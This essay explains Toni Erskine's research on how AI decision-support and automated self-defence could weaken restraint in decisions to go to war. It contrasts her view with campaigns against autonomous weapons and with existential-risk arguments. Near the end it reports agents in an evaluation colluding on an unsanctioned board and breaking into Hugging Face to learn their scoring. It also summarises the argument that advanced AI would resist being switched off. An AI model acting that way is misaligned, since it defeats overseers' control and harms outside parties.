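# Toni Erskine on AI and the decision to go to war

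## Erskine's claim: look at the decision to go to war, not only at the weapons

Toni Erskine, Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University (ANU), argues that too little of the debate about artificial intelligence in war concerns how governments decide whether to go to war. Most of the debate is about machines that take part in the fighting, above all lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Erskine expects AI to influence the decision to go to war too, and soon, with technology that already exists.

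Erskine's background is in moral philosophy and international relations. Her profile in Australian Outlook, *Professor Toni Erskine*, lists among her fields the ethics and laws of war and the "institutional moral agency" of formal organisations, the idea that a state or a corporation can itself hold duties and deserve blame, apart from the people who work in it. From 2022 to 2025 she led a project on AI and resort-to-force decisions, meaning a state's decisions on whether and when to begin a war or military intervention. The Australian Department of Defence funded the project. Erskine (2025) reports in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* that she and Steven Miller, who directs the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center, convened two workshops at ANU, and that the participants tried out their draft recommendations on senior Australian officials in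 July 2024.

### The rules on starting a war

The just war tradition, a centuries-old body of moral thought, separates jus ad bellum, the moral and legal principles on when going to war is permissible, from jus in bello, the principles on how armies may fight once a war has begun. A state can satisfy one and violate the other, for example if its soldiers spare every civilian in a war their government had no right to start. Software that proposes bombing targets raises questions of jus in bello. Erskine wants people to also consider the jus ad bellum questions raised by software that estimates whether a neighbour is about to invade.

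The main jus ad bellum criteria are these:

- Just cause: the state needs a grave enough reason, in the standard modern view defence of itself or of others against aggression. Some theorists add the protection of foreign populations from mass atrocities.
- Legitimate authority: a body entitled to decide on war must make the decision.
- Last resort: no less harmful means could achieve the war's legitimate aim.
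- Proportionality: the harm of the war as a whole must not outweigh the good it seeks. (Jus in bello has a proportionality rule of its own, which applies to single attacks.)
- Reasonable chance of success: a state may not spend lives on a war it has no real prospect of winning.

Many versions add a right intention. Many of these tests matter for the argument about AI because they require predictions, such as whether another month of sanctions would work, how many people a war will kill, or who will win it. Legitimate authority is the exception because it concerns who decides.

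International law also governs the decision to go to war. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force. Customary law requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate.

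The hard cases are those in which a state considers striking first. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes a long dispute over whether a state may strike before the enemy's attack lands. Various states and scholars accept this when the need to respond is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate, a formula from an 1842 letter by the US Secretary of State Daniel Webster. Others would let a state act earlier, in the last feasible window before a serious threat becomes an attack. On either view, the legality of the strike depends on a prediction, and machine learning is designed to make predictions.

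### From the battlefield to the war-room

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, which introduced the project's first collection of articles in 2024, Erskine and Miller called for a shift "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". This moves attention from soldiers who choose and engage targets to leaders who choose war or peace, and from international humanitarian law, which regulates fighting, to the UN Charter. Borrowing a comparison from Deeks and her co-authors, they argue that if a machine that might "decide" to kill one enemy soldier provokes so much legal and ethical debate, a machine that could determine whether a nation goes to war, with thousands or millions of lives at risk, deserves at least as much.

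They see two ways existing AI could enter into the decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, in which a system calculates and carries out a forceful response by itself. The other is decision-support systems, software that gives predictions or recommendations to the people who make the final decision.

Cyber defence is the clearest case of automated self-defence. A hostile operation can cross a network faster than any official can assess it, so a state may be tempted to let software strike back at the attacking computers. According to Deeks and colleagues, programmers of a lawful system would have to make it classify the incoming operation as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference, launch a response of the matching legal kind, and keep that response within the limits of necessity and proportionality. Lawyers disagree about each of these steps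 even when they have months to consider them. If two states both run such systems, they "may find themselves in an armed conflict without either immediately knowing it". A third party could also provoke a war deliberately by routing its attack through an innocent country's critical infrastructure, so that the automatic response hits that infrastructure.

Physical machines could produce the same result. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) discusses a scenario from a *New York Times* blog. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and both robots open fire, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or injured. The blog post was mostly about autonomous weapons in ongoing conflicts, but Deeks noticed that its opening scene was about how a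 conflict starts.

Erskine's distinction between weapons and the decision to go to war is also less clear in the border scene than it first looks. The robots are killer robots in the ordinary sense, so any rule restraining such weapons would also restrain this way into war. The distinction is much clearer for decision-support systems, because they only give advice and there is no weapon to regulate.

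The nearest real case of that second route comes from Afghanistan, where US special forces and Silicon Valley contractors reportedly tested a tool to predict Taliban attacks. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, cite it, along with tests by the security consultancy Rhombus Power, as evidence that people have already tried using machine learning to anticipate aggression. Such tools look for patterns in past data and estimate what usually follows. A cabinet might use one to estimate how likely a rival's military exercises this month are to end in an invasion, though the cabinet would still make the decision. The Afghan tool is only partial evidence, because it forecast insurgent attacks during a war that was well under way, and nobody used it to decide whether to start one.

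Deeks and colleagues imagine a state using such software to weigh the damage from waiting too long against the damage from striking when no attack was coming, as well as to provide warnings. It might also identify which target to hit to stop an assault most effectively. They suspect that political and military leaders rarely work through false alarms and missed warnings as carefully as health officials do, and software could help them do so.

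### Why Erskine calls it inevitable

Erskine and Miller accept that AI now plays only a limited and indirect role in decisions to go to war, mostly through intelligence agencies. These agencies use AI to collect and analyse information that eventually reaches leaders. But Erskine and Miller hold that more direct contributions are "imminent and inevitable", and they give three reasons.

The oldest is that AI has spread to many other kinds of decision. Their examples include medical diagnosis, policing, insurance, welfare payments, aviation and predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Decisions on war also depend on judging threats and guessing consequences, so they see no reason to expect these decisions to be an exception.

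Rivalry is another reason for governments to adopt these tools. A government that believes its adversary is getting faster and better-informed advice will not want to go without it. This reason holds even if the tools are not good, as long as each side fears that the other has them.

The newest reason comes from the technology companies, which Erskine and Miller discuss at length in their 2026 article. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, though it kept a ban on using them to develop weapons. That November Anthropic joined with the data firm Palantir and with Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to the same customers. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to build AI for weapons,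 and in June the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels. Erskine and Miller add that the companies benefit commercially from talk of a race with China, because it helps them resist regulation. On this account, the companies encourage the fear of falling behind that leads governments to buy from them.

The comparison with other fields is the weakest of these reasons. A lender can train a model on a vast number of past loans and soon learns which borrowers defaulted. Wars provide no comparable data. Deeks and colleagues point out that there have been fairly few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945 and that their circumstances differ enormously. States also bluff, so troop movements like Iraq's towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s need not mean that an attack is coming. Thin data would make the predictions poor but would not stop a worried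 government from buying them, so the forecast that governments will adopt these systems could still be right even where the case for adopting them is bad.

The company announcements are good evidence that firms are supplying these tools, but weaker evidence that cabinets use them. Scale AI adapted Meta's model for defence customers and advertised it for planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities", while Anduril's partnership with OpenAI aimed at air defence. Erskine and Miller say these products "map directly" onto the tools that resort-to-force decisions would need. That seems a little strong. The obvious users are staff officers and intelligence analysts, whose work would reach a head of government as a briefing and so add to the indirect influence that already exists.

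Governments have so far declined to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons entirely to machines. Erskine and Miller themselves write that this idea "seems to have died a rapid death", with the United States, Britain and France all pledging to keep the decision under human control. A state can evidently refuse a form of automation when the danger is plain enough. "Inevitable" therefore describes decision-support systems, which can enter through ordinary office software and intelligence work, better than automated self-defence, which somebody has to authorise.

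Erskine and her co-author are more careful about this than their headline phrase suggests. Later in the article they concede that their proposal "remains speculative", but argue that the speculation is based on current technology, observed changes in other fields and developments that have already begun. That is a fair description of the proposal, which is a reasoned forecast whose indirect part is already true.

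### The forerunners and the project's four complications

Deeks, Lubell and Murray raised the subject before Erskine, in an article that circulated in 2018 and appeared in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* in 2019. They called it inevitable that governments would use machine learning to help decide "whether, when, and how to resort to force", and they separated algorithms that inform self-defence from algorithms that carry it out. Deeks wrote at the time that they thought theirs was the first project on the question, and Erskine and Miller credit it as a pioneering exception to the general neglect of the subject.

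The earlier article takes a legal perspective, and much of it is about whether a state could build such a tool responsibly. One of its better points is that the legal terms are hard to translate into code. "Necessity" and "proportionality" are contested ideas that shift with context and changes of government, while a programmer needs something definite to write down. A state that reads the Charter permissively would train its system on different examples from a state that hesitates to use force, and each system would present its state's existing outlook as the result of a calculation. Erskine keeps the legal framework but focuses on how taking the advice affects people and institutions, including whether they remain as willing to hold back.

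Her project with Miller groups the problems under four headings, which they call "complications":

1. AI displaces human judgement, so a rival who counts on human fear and hesitation, or who fires a warning shot that software cannot read as a warning, may set off an escalation that neither side wanted.
2. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept computer outputs without questioning them, can leave decision makers less likely to use their own expertise and less able to keep it up.
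3. Machine-learning systems are often opaque even to their users, which could leave a government unable to explain its war to its citizens or to other states.
4. AI can alter the organisations that make the decision, including their chains of command.

The last of these has softened over time. In 2024 Erskine and Miller expected AI to make the existing failings of large organisations worse, but by August 2025 Erskine was writing that its effects might degrade or enhance decision making. Not all the contributors had been pessimists. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, for instance, argue in the project's policy report that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear.

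In their 2026 article, Erskine and Miller call autonomous weapons and the targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza "important objects of study", and they ask that attention "also encompass" the decision to fight. Most of Erskine's own work concerns decision support, where a human leader reads the computer's output and gives the order. The computer cannot start a war itself, so the argument does not depend on a future machine that escapes human control.

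## How AI advice could weaken restraint

Erskine worries that AI advice could make war more likely, even if a human leader still gives the order, by weakening compliance with norms of restraint. These are the widely accepted international principles that limit when and how states use force. She thinks leaders could still sincerely believe in these norms but comply with them less, because the tools change how leaders see their own part in the decision and what they accept as a good enough reason for war. She developed this concern in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), where she named two risks, misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility. In 2025, she and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, added a third, institutional atrophy.

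### Misplaced responsibility

The risk of misplaced responsibility is that leaders treat an AI tool as able to bear responsibility for their decision. Calling this a mistake requires an account of who can bear responsibility, which Erskine sets out in *AI and the future of IR* (2024). A moral agent, in her sense, can deliberate, reflect on its own conduct and act on the result, so it makes sense to give it duties and to blame it for failing them. Most states qualify, although they are not human and feel nothing, because they have procedures for gathering information, reaching decisions and reviewing what they did. Small children do not yet qualify. Erskine therefore cannot dismiss machines just because they lack consciousness or emotions, and she does not try to.

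In Erskine's view, current AI lacks "reflexive autonomy". A machine would have it only if it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it, act for reasons of its own and genuinely choose to do otherwise. The US Navy calls its Phalanx ship-defence system autonomous because it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, but it still carries out the plans of the people who designed and operate it. On her account, the same is true of software that estimates the chance of an invasion.

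Erskine leaves open whether some later machine could pass this test. The test is harder to apply to software that criticises and rewrites its own plans as it works, because someone would have to decide how much of that is real reflection. Her conclusion about leaders holds either way, because she argues that when several moral agents act together, each keeps full responsibility for its own part. A president who saw the machine as a partner would therefore have no reason to feel less responsible, even if it really were one.

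Leaders may still feel that the decision is not theirs. Erskine draws on Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems and warns of a "moral buffer", in which people start to see the system as an agent with a will of its own and put some ethical distance between themselves and what they do with it. Opacity makes this easier, because a minister who cannot follow how the software reached its result is badly placed to dispute it. Politicians have also long been tempted to share out blame, and a computer is convenient to blame because it cannot object. Erskine recalls the political scientist Michael Barnett's complaint about guilty parties who name so many other culprits that their own share shrinks to almost nothing.

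Erskine also tells a story about how readily soldiers misread machines. An engineer built a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect, which lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept crawling. When it was down to its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. Erskine infers that people who attribute suffering to such a simple machine might attribute responsibility to a more sophisticated one. The story is suggestive, but pity and deference are different reactions. The colonel overruled the engineer's plan for the robot, whereas Erskine worries that leaders will fail to overrule the computer.

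Suppose that during a crisis an AI system rates an attack as probable and recommends striking first. The head of government thinks of the assessment as the system's own and so asks fewer questions about whether mediation could still work or how many people the war would kill. The officials who prepared the briefing thought of the outputs they relied on in the same way. The principles of last resort and proportionality still apply, and everyone involved may say so, but each of them assumes that whether the war satisfies these principles was checked elsewhere.

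Erskine and Miller describe an extreme case involving nuclear weapons, in which the few people entitled to order their use end up merely endorsing outputs they cannot understand or audit. They add that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make this worse. Their fluent text reads like deliberation, so a leader may mistake a recommendation for a reasoned or even ethical judgement.

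### Predicted permissibility

A leader could accept full responsibility for a war and still be misled by AI predictions. Erskine calls this the risk of predicted permissibility, in which the predictions give false certainty to judgements about whether a war is justified. In the project's policy report, she writes of "unwarranted certainty and singularity". The certainty is unwarranted because the output is a statistical guess. She uses "singularity" to mean that a question with several defensible answers appears to have only one.

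To judge whether war is a last resort, a cabinet has to think of peaceful alternatives, compare the harm each would do and decide how long to keep trying. Software might estimate that further sanctions have a 10% chance of succeeding. That would be useful, but it covers only one option, as the developers defined it. It doesn't settle whether a 10% chance is worth waiting for when the other choice is war, or whether a mediator should try something new. Ministers under pressure may still treat the figure as proof that they have reached the last resort. Erskine thinks the standard could weaken in this way, because the government would still ask whether war is a last resort but answer with a number that measures something narrower.

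Similarly, a model could forecast how many people a war would kill, but deciding whether the war is proportionate also takes a moral judgement, such as whether a province's freedom is worth that many deaths.

The requirement of a reasonable chance of success seems better suited to software because it is partly a question of odds. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines it alongside the "probability of escalation", a newer principle meant for uses of force short of war. He grants that these two principles seem the most suited to AI's probabilistic reasoning, but thinks optimism about using AI to apply them is largely misplaced. In a brief for the project, he argues that the speed and false confidence of algorithmic advice dull people's sense of what is tragic about violence. Somebody also has to define success, and an estimate that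 an army has an 80% chance of taking a capital does not account for the occupation that follows.

Some arithmetic helps with the remaining case, an apparently imminent attack. The following figures are hypothetical and do not come from Erskine. Suppose that a warning system catches 90% of coming attacks, that it gives false alarms in 5% of quiet periods, and that attacks come in 1% of periods. Over 10,000 periods the results would look like this:

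| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack coming | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet period | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms precede a real attack, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

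The result is low because attacks are so rare that false alarms in 5% of quiet periods far outnumber correct alarms for 90% of attacks. A minister who remembers only that the system catches 90% of attacks could easily believe that an alarm means a 90% chance of war.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that attacks come in 1% of periods. If the true rate were 0.5%, an alarm would mean an 8% chance of attack, and if it were 2%, the chance would be 27%. With so few past attacks, any estimate of that rate would be partly guesswork. In a crisis where officials already had good reason to put the danger at 20%, the same alarm would raise it to about 82%. Somebody therefore has to judge separately how dangerous the situation was before the alarm went off.

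A jump in the probability of an attack from 1% to 15% would still be a good reason to telephone the other government or put air defences on alert. But if a state struck at every alarm, about 85 of every 100 strikes would hit a country with no attack under way. The state would have trouble discovering its mistake, because after a strike it can't see what would have happened without one. Even a 99% probability would not show that the state had exhausted peaceful means, since a telephone call might still stop the attack.

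It is less clear why false certainty should favour war over peace, since the same software could calm a frightened cabinet by showing a low probability of attack. Erskine holds that false certainty, if nobody addresses it, would make starting a war appear more permissible in particular cases. The best reason to expect this is that the law forbids force by default, so a state needs to justify itself only if it wants to fight. It then has to show that it falls under an exception, and Erskine and Davis point out that a prediction gives it something to cite. The argument is therefore more convincing for governments that already want to act than for cautious ones.

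### Institutional atrophy

Erskine and Davis also discuss institutional atrophy, the risk that a state relying on AI loses its capacity, as an organisation, to learn from past decisions. By institutional learning they mean that the organisation reflects on what it did, commits to change, and alters its rules and procedures so that it behaves differently whoever is in office. Machine learning is very different, because a model that adjusts its parameters is not reviewing its own conduct.

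Their example is Britain after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which critics widely condemned as a violation of the principles on resorting to force. In 2009 Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced a public inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, into how ministers had reached their decision. Seven years later, the Iraq Inquiry concluded that they had not exhausted the peaceful alternatives, so war was not yet a last resort, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. It also set out lessons for future decisions. In 2017 the UK's National Security Adviser described the work that followed, which dealt with the flow of information and advice, the culture of the national security departments and ways of revising a strategy that is going wrong.

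Erskine and Davis do not claim that these reforms will last or prevent another unjustified war. The account of the reforms comes from the government that made them, so the case is better evidence of what institutional learning looks like than of how well it works. It also shows that institutions need to be able to reconstruct a decision to learn from it. Chilcot's team could do this because officials had left records and could answer questions about why they had believed what they wrote.

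Erskine and Davis think AI could interfere with this because they expect it to be present throughout the process. They call the prospect "Borgs in the org", a phrase from earlier research on organisations that alludes to the part-machine species in *Star Trek*. A prime minister can ask a human adviser to leave the room, but would find it much harder to exclude software that had sorted the intelligence, ranked the threats and compared the options before the meeting. Erskine and Davis name four obstacles to learning that AI's presence would create.

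One obstacle is that AI could disrupt the way the state deliberates. Representatives of Rhombus Power have urged the US government to reorganise processes designed around human input. Erskine and Davis expect such changes to break existing chains of command, lines of accountability and routines for reviewing decisions. They accept that a state could rebuild these in time, so this obstacle may be temporary.

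AI advice could also obscure parts of the decision. A system's output log shows what the system recommended but not why, so the log provides less transparency than it may seem to. If Chilcot's team had found that ministers relied on a threat score of 0.87 for Iraq, it could have established who saw the score and when. But if even the developers could not explain the score, nobody could have said what had gone wrong or what to change. Deeks describes a "double black box", in which national security secrecy surrounds an opaque algorithm. Erskine and Davis admit that secrecy has always hampered inquiries like Chilcot's, so their claim has to be that AI makes an existing problem worse.

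They also expect the state itself to develop automation bias. In the weaker version, analysts, generals and ministers each defer to a machine, and the effect compounds as their work moves up the hierarchy. In the stronger version, the deference becomes part of the rules. A ministry might shorten the time it allows for checking a certain kind of prediction, staff might come to see the check as a formality, and eventually someone might abolish it. Sceptical officials would then have no procedure for raising their doubts, and a later review would have no checks to examine.

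The remaining obstacle is conservatism. Large organisations already resist change, which gives them some stability. Machine-learning systems add to this resistance because developers train them on past data, and they process new situations using old patterns. A proposal with no precedent may never appear among the options. This is a serious drawback for a state trying to reform after a bad war, because its data would record the habits it wants to leave behind. But conservatism could also favour restraint in a country with a long record of settling disputes by negotiation, because its data would include that record.

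Institutional learning matters for restraint because it affects how states respond to criticism. When other governments condemn a war as unnecessary, a state capable of learning can examine the charge, work out why it departed from the norm and change how it makes decisions. It may also reject the charge after examining it, so Erskine and Davis call institutional learning necessary but not sufficient for internalising norms of restraint. A state that has lost this capacity could repeat its mistakes about just cause and last resort while its leaders continue to praise both principles. If many states lost it, Erskine and Davis expect the norms themselves to decay.

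"Necessary" fits internalising a norm better than complying with one, because a government can stay out of a war for fear of sanctions or defeat without having learned anything. Erskine and Davis call their article an initial provocation for others to test, and they give no case of a state whose capacity to learn has declined because of AI. Opacity and unchecked deference seem the most convincing obstacles, since each would remove something that the Iraq Inquiry plainly needed.

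### Legitimate authority

Erskine and Davis leave legitimate authority out of their list of criteria for going to war, though they present the list as a selection. Erskine comes closest to discussing it in her 2024 article, where she warns that people may come to see their military tools as "sites of legitimate authority". She does not go on to argue that a war begun on a machine's advice would breach the criterion.

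Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, imagines a state that deploys an autonomous weapons system in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups abroad. One day the system pieces together evidence of an imminent attack, determines that diplomacy cannot stop it, and strikes. It may notify the human part of the military, but nobody has time to respond or any means of changing its course. Phillips supposes that everything goes as well as possible: the threat was real, the machines keep civilian casualties to a minimum, and the attack never comes. He asks, "Who went to war here?" On the usual view, only a legitimate state may start a war, but this government learned of the war after it had begun. Phillips concludes that the system violates the requirement of legitimate authority even when it gets everything else right.

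One could reply that the state authorised the system's actions in advance, when it switched the system on. International law already treats the acts of bodies that a state has empowered as acts of the state. Phillips answers that the strongest supporters of such weapons see them as impartial enforcers of the law, and that a war fought purely in the name of justice would not express any nation's political will. That answer works against those supporters but is weaker against a government with modest aims. A parliament could authorise automatic fire only against incoming missiles, and the system would then be carrying out the parliament's decision.

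Phillips also considers giving up the criterion. If a war has a just cause and passes every other test, perhaps it should not matter who starts it, and he finds it hard to imagine a sufficiently competent machine starting the Iraq War. He weighs this against the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji's argument that the people in whose name a state fights, and the people it claims to be helping, should both be able to veto the war. The United States fought the Gulf War partly to free Kuwaitis from Iraqi occupation, so if Kuwaitis had objected, that would have been a strong sign that something was wrong with the war. A machine that acts before anyone can object removes this safeguard. The veto argument is the better one because it also applies to the parliament with modest aims. A government cannot learn from a general authorisation whether its people would support the particular war that the system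 is about to begin.

Deeks approaches the same problem through domestic law. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), she considers states that come to think they need autonomous systems to counter hypersonic missiles and other attacks too fast for humans to decide how to respond. Using such a system to initiate force may amount to delegating the decision to start a war. Even when the delegate is a person, there are complicated questions about whether a country's leader may delegate that decision and whether it would be wise. She wants any state planning such a system to check first whether its own law allows it.

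Blame is easier to assign under international law. Deeks argues in Erskine's policy report that a state has probably broken international law if its AI system wrongly starts a conflict because of poor training, data that an enemy has tampered with, or an unexpected interaction with another state's system. The state would have a defence if it had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, or had another recognised excuse. So a state can be responsible for a war that no person in it decided to begin. The war's victims can then hold the state to account, but the war still lacks the decision by an entitled body that legitimate authority requires.

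When AI only supports the decision, a president or a parliament still makes it, so the criterion is formally met, but it may be unclear how much of the deciding they really do. If opaque software leaves a state unable to explain why it went to war, as Erskine and Miller fear, citizens and other governments could reasonably doubt that the decision was legitimate, especially if a private company controlled the system. Bianca Baggiarini, another contributor to the project, adds that making the software technically transparent would not be enough for a democracy, because the government would also have to be open about the politics of the decision.

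Legislatures already vote on wars without seeing all the secret intelligence, but a committee can usually summon the analyst behind a report, and an inquiry can read the minutes. Sarah Logan, who also worked on the project, expects AI to displace some of those records. She proposes borrowing from international criminal law, whose rules of evidence allow a court to assign responsibility without a complete internal record. That could help hold leaders to account after an unjust war, but it would come too late for a parliament deciding whether to authorise a war.

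## Three views of which military AI danger comes first

People who disagree about which danger from military AI comes first are often answering two separate questions. One is whether to worry about existing systems or more capable future ones. The other is whether the harm will start on the battlefield or in the war-room. Erskine worries about existing systems and expects the harm to start in the war-room. Like campaigners against killer robots, she focuses on the near term, but she wants them to consider the war-room as well as the battlefield. She is further from people who put first the existential risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control of its future, because she disagrees with them about both when the danger arrives and how it works.

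| View | Which systems | Where the harm starts | How it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield first | Existing weapons and their near successors | In the fighting | A machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision |
| Erskine | Existing systems, mainly those that advise | In a government's deliberations | Leaders defer to the output and lose restraint |
| Existential risk first | Mainly future systems more capable than people | Anywhere, including inside an AI company | AI pursues aims that nobody chose and nobody can stop it |

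### The case for weapons first

Campaigners against autonomous weapons can already point to deaths. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The *New York Times* reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them, with no human operator. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls this the first reported use of killer robots against civilians.

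Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. They contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. The experts believe an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, where it picks its own target, such as a propane tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that this drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target.

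The evidence is fairly detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and their article does not show the one that killed the three people. "Fully autonomous" needs some qualification, because a person apparently chose the petrol station. The drone then selected the object to hit there, which is enough to meet the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Armies had previously used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Export controls may not slow this down much, because the Nvidia computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

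The day after the newspaper's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that they first asked states in 2023 to act by 2026, and that states had not done so. The line may not have been crossed yet, because the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for fuel tanks, although it still harmed people at the petrol station.

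Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues for urgency in similar terms. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes his statement that states have "critical choices to make right now about the future of armed conflicts". Türk wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Some people who also care about civilians hold an opposing view. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (El País, 2026) mentions experts who think autonomous weapons are safer than those that humans direct.

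Türk spoke ahead of a conference in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Midway through the conference, it counted 98 in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts cannot cover the same group of states, because 130 exceeds the convention's membership. Supporters far outnumbered opponents on either count, but the convention works by consensus, and the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations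 and the parties will keep talking until 2028.

A campaigner could fairly say that this is the worst time to ask diplomats to turn their attention from autonomous weapons. These weapons have reported victims, a fairly clear definition and a draft text that, by Moffett's account, more than 70 states wanted to take into negotiations. Erskine's concern has none of these yet. She asks only for attention to widen, but diplomats have limited time, and the two issues compete for it.

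Moffett thinks that AI used in decisions about strikes has been more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than killer robots. Israel's Lavender system reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza, and an American system, Maven, has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day. On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US-Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still flagged as part of a military compound, although it had been separated from the compound years earlier. Officials blamed the outdated data rather than the technology.

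The Minab strike gives Erskine some indirect support. People were responsible for approving targets, and nobody corrected the record in time. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have addressed that failure. But the mistake was in choosing what to hit after leaders had decided to fight, so we can learn little from it about whether similar errors would affect the decision to start a war.

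### The case for uncontrolled AI first

Someone who puts existential risk first would say that people who hold either of these views are preparing for the smaller catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose what a system ends up pursuing. A system far more capable than people, with different aims, would have reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and if it succeeded, people would get no second attempt.

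Some AI developers share the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Moffett quotes him accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warning that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger. These statements show that the worry is sincere and common among people who know the technology well, but not that it is correct.

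An incident in July 2026 provides more concrete evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. The incident shows existing systems coordinating to get past limits that people had set, though it falls far short of an attempt to destroy humanity.

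Erskine and Miller had rejected this view six months earlier, in January 2026. They wrote that the danger is "simulated capacities that may entice those in power to cede responsibility", not AI developing new properties and escaping human control. A language model produces a statistically likely sequence of words. On their account, it does not seek the truth, reflect or understand what it is conveying, and even its correct output is made up. Leaders who miss this are more exposed to automation bias and the risk of misplaced responsibility.

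This is a sensible warning to leaders, but it doesn't answer the existential-risk argument. An agent needs to be good at hacking to break into a company's network, but it doesn't need to deliberate in the full human sense. After the Hugging Face attack, the contrast between simulated capacities and lost control looks too sharp, because the same system could impress a minister with its simulated capacities and also act outside its limits. The two dangers could also occur together. If agents like these broke into a foreign government's network, that government would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, even though no one had ordered the intrusion.

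Erskine also claims that fear of future AI takes attention away from present harm. This fear "obscures a grave and insidious challenge that is already here", according to the Australian National University's abstract for her John Gee Memorial Lecture. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a general version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

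This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the scholars and policymakers Erskine mostly discusses, because research budgets and diplomats' time are limited. Nobody seems to have measured whether talk of extinction has drawn their attention away from AI's role in decisions to go to war. Moffett's article is a small example of the opposite, since it uses AI companies' warnings to introduce a discussion of targeting in Gaza and Iran.

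### Erskine's exception for nuclear weapons

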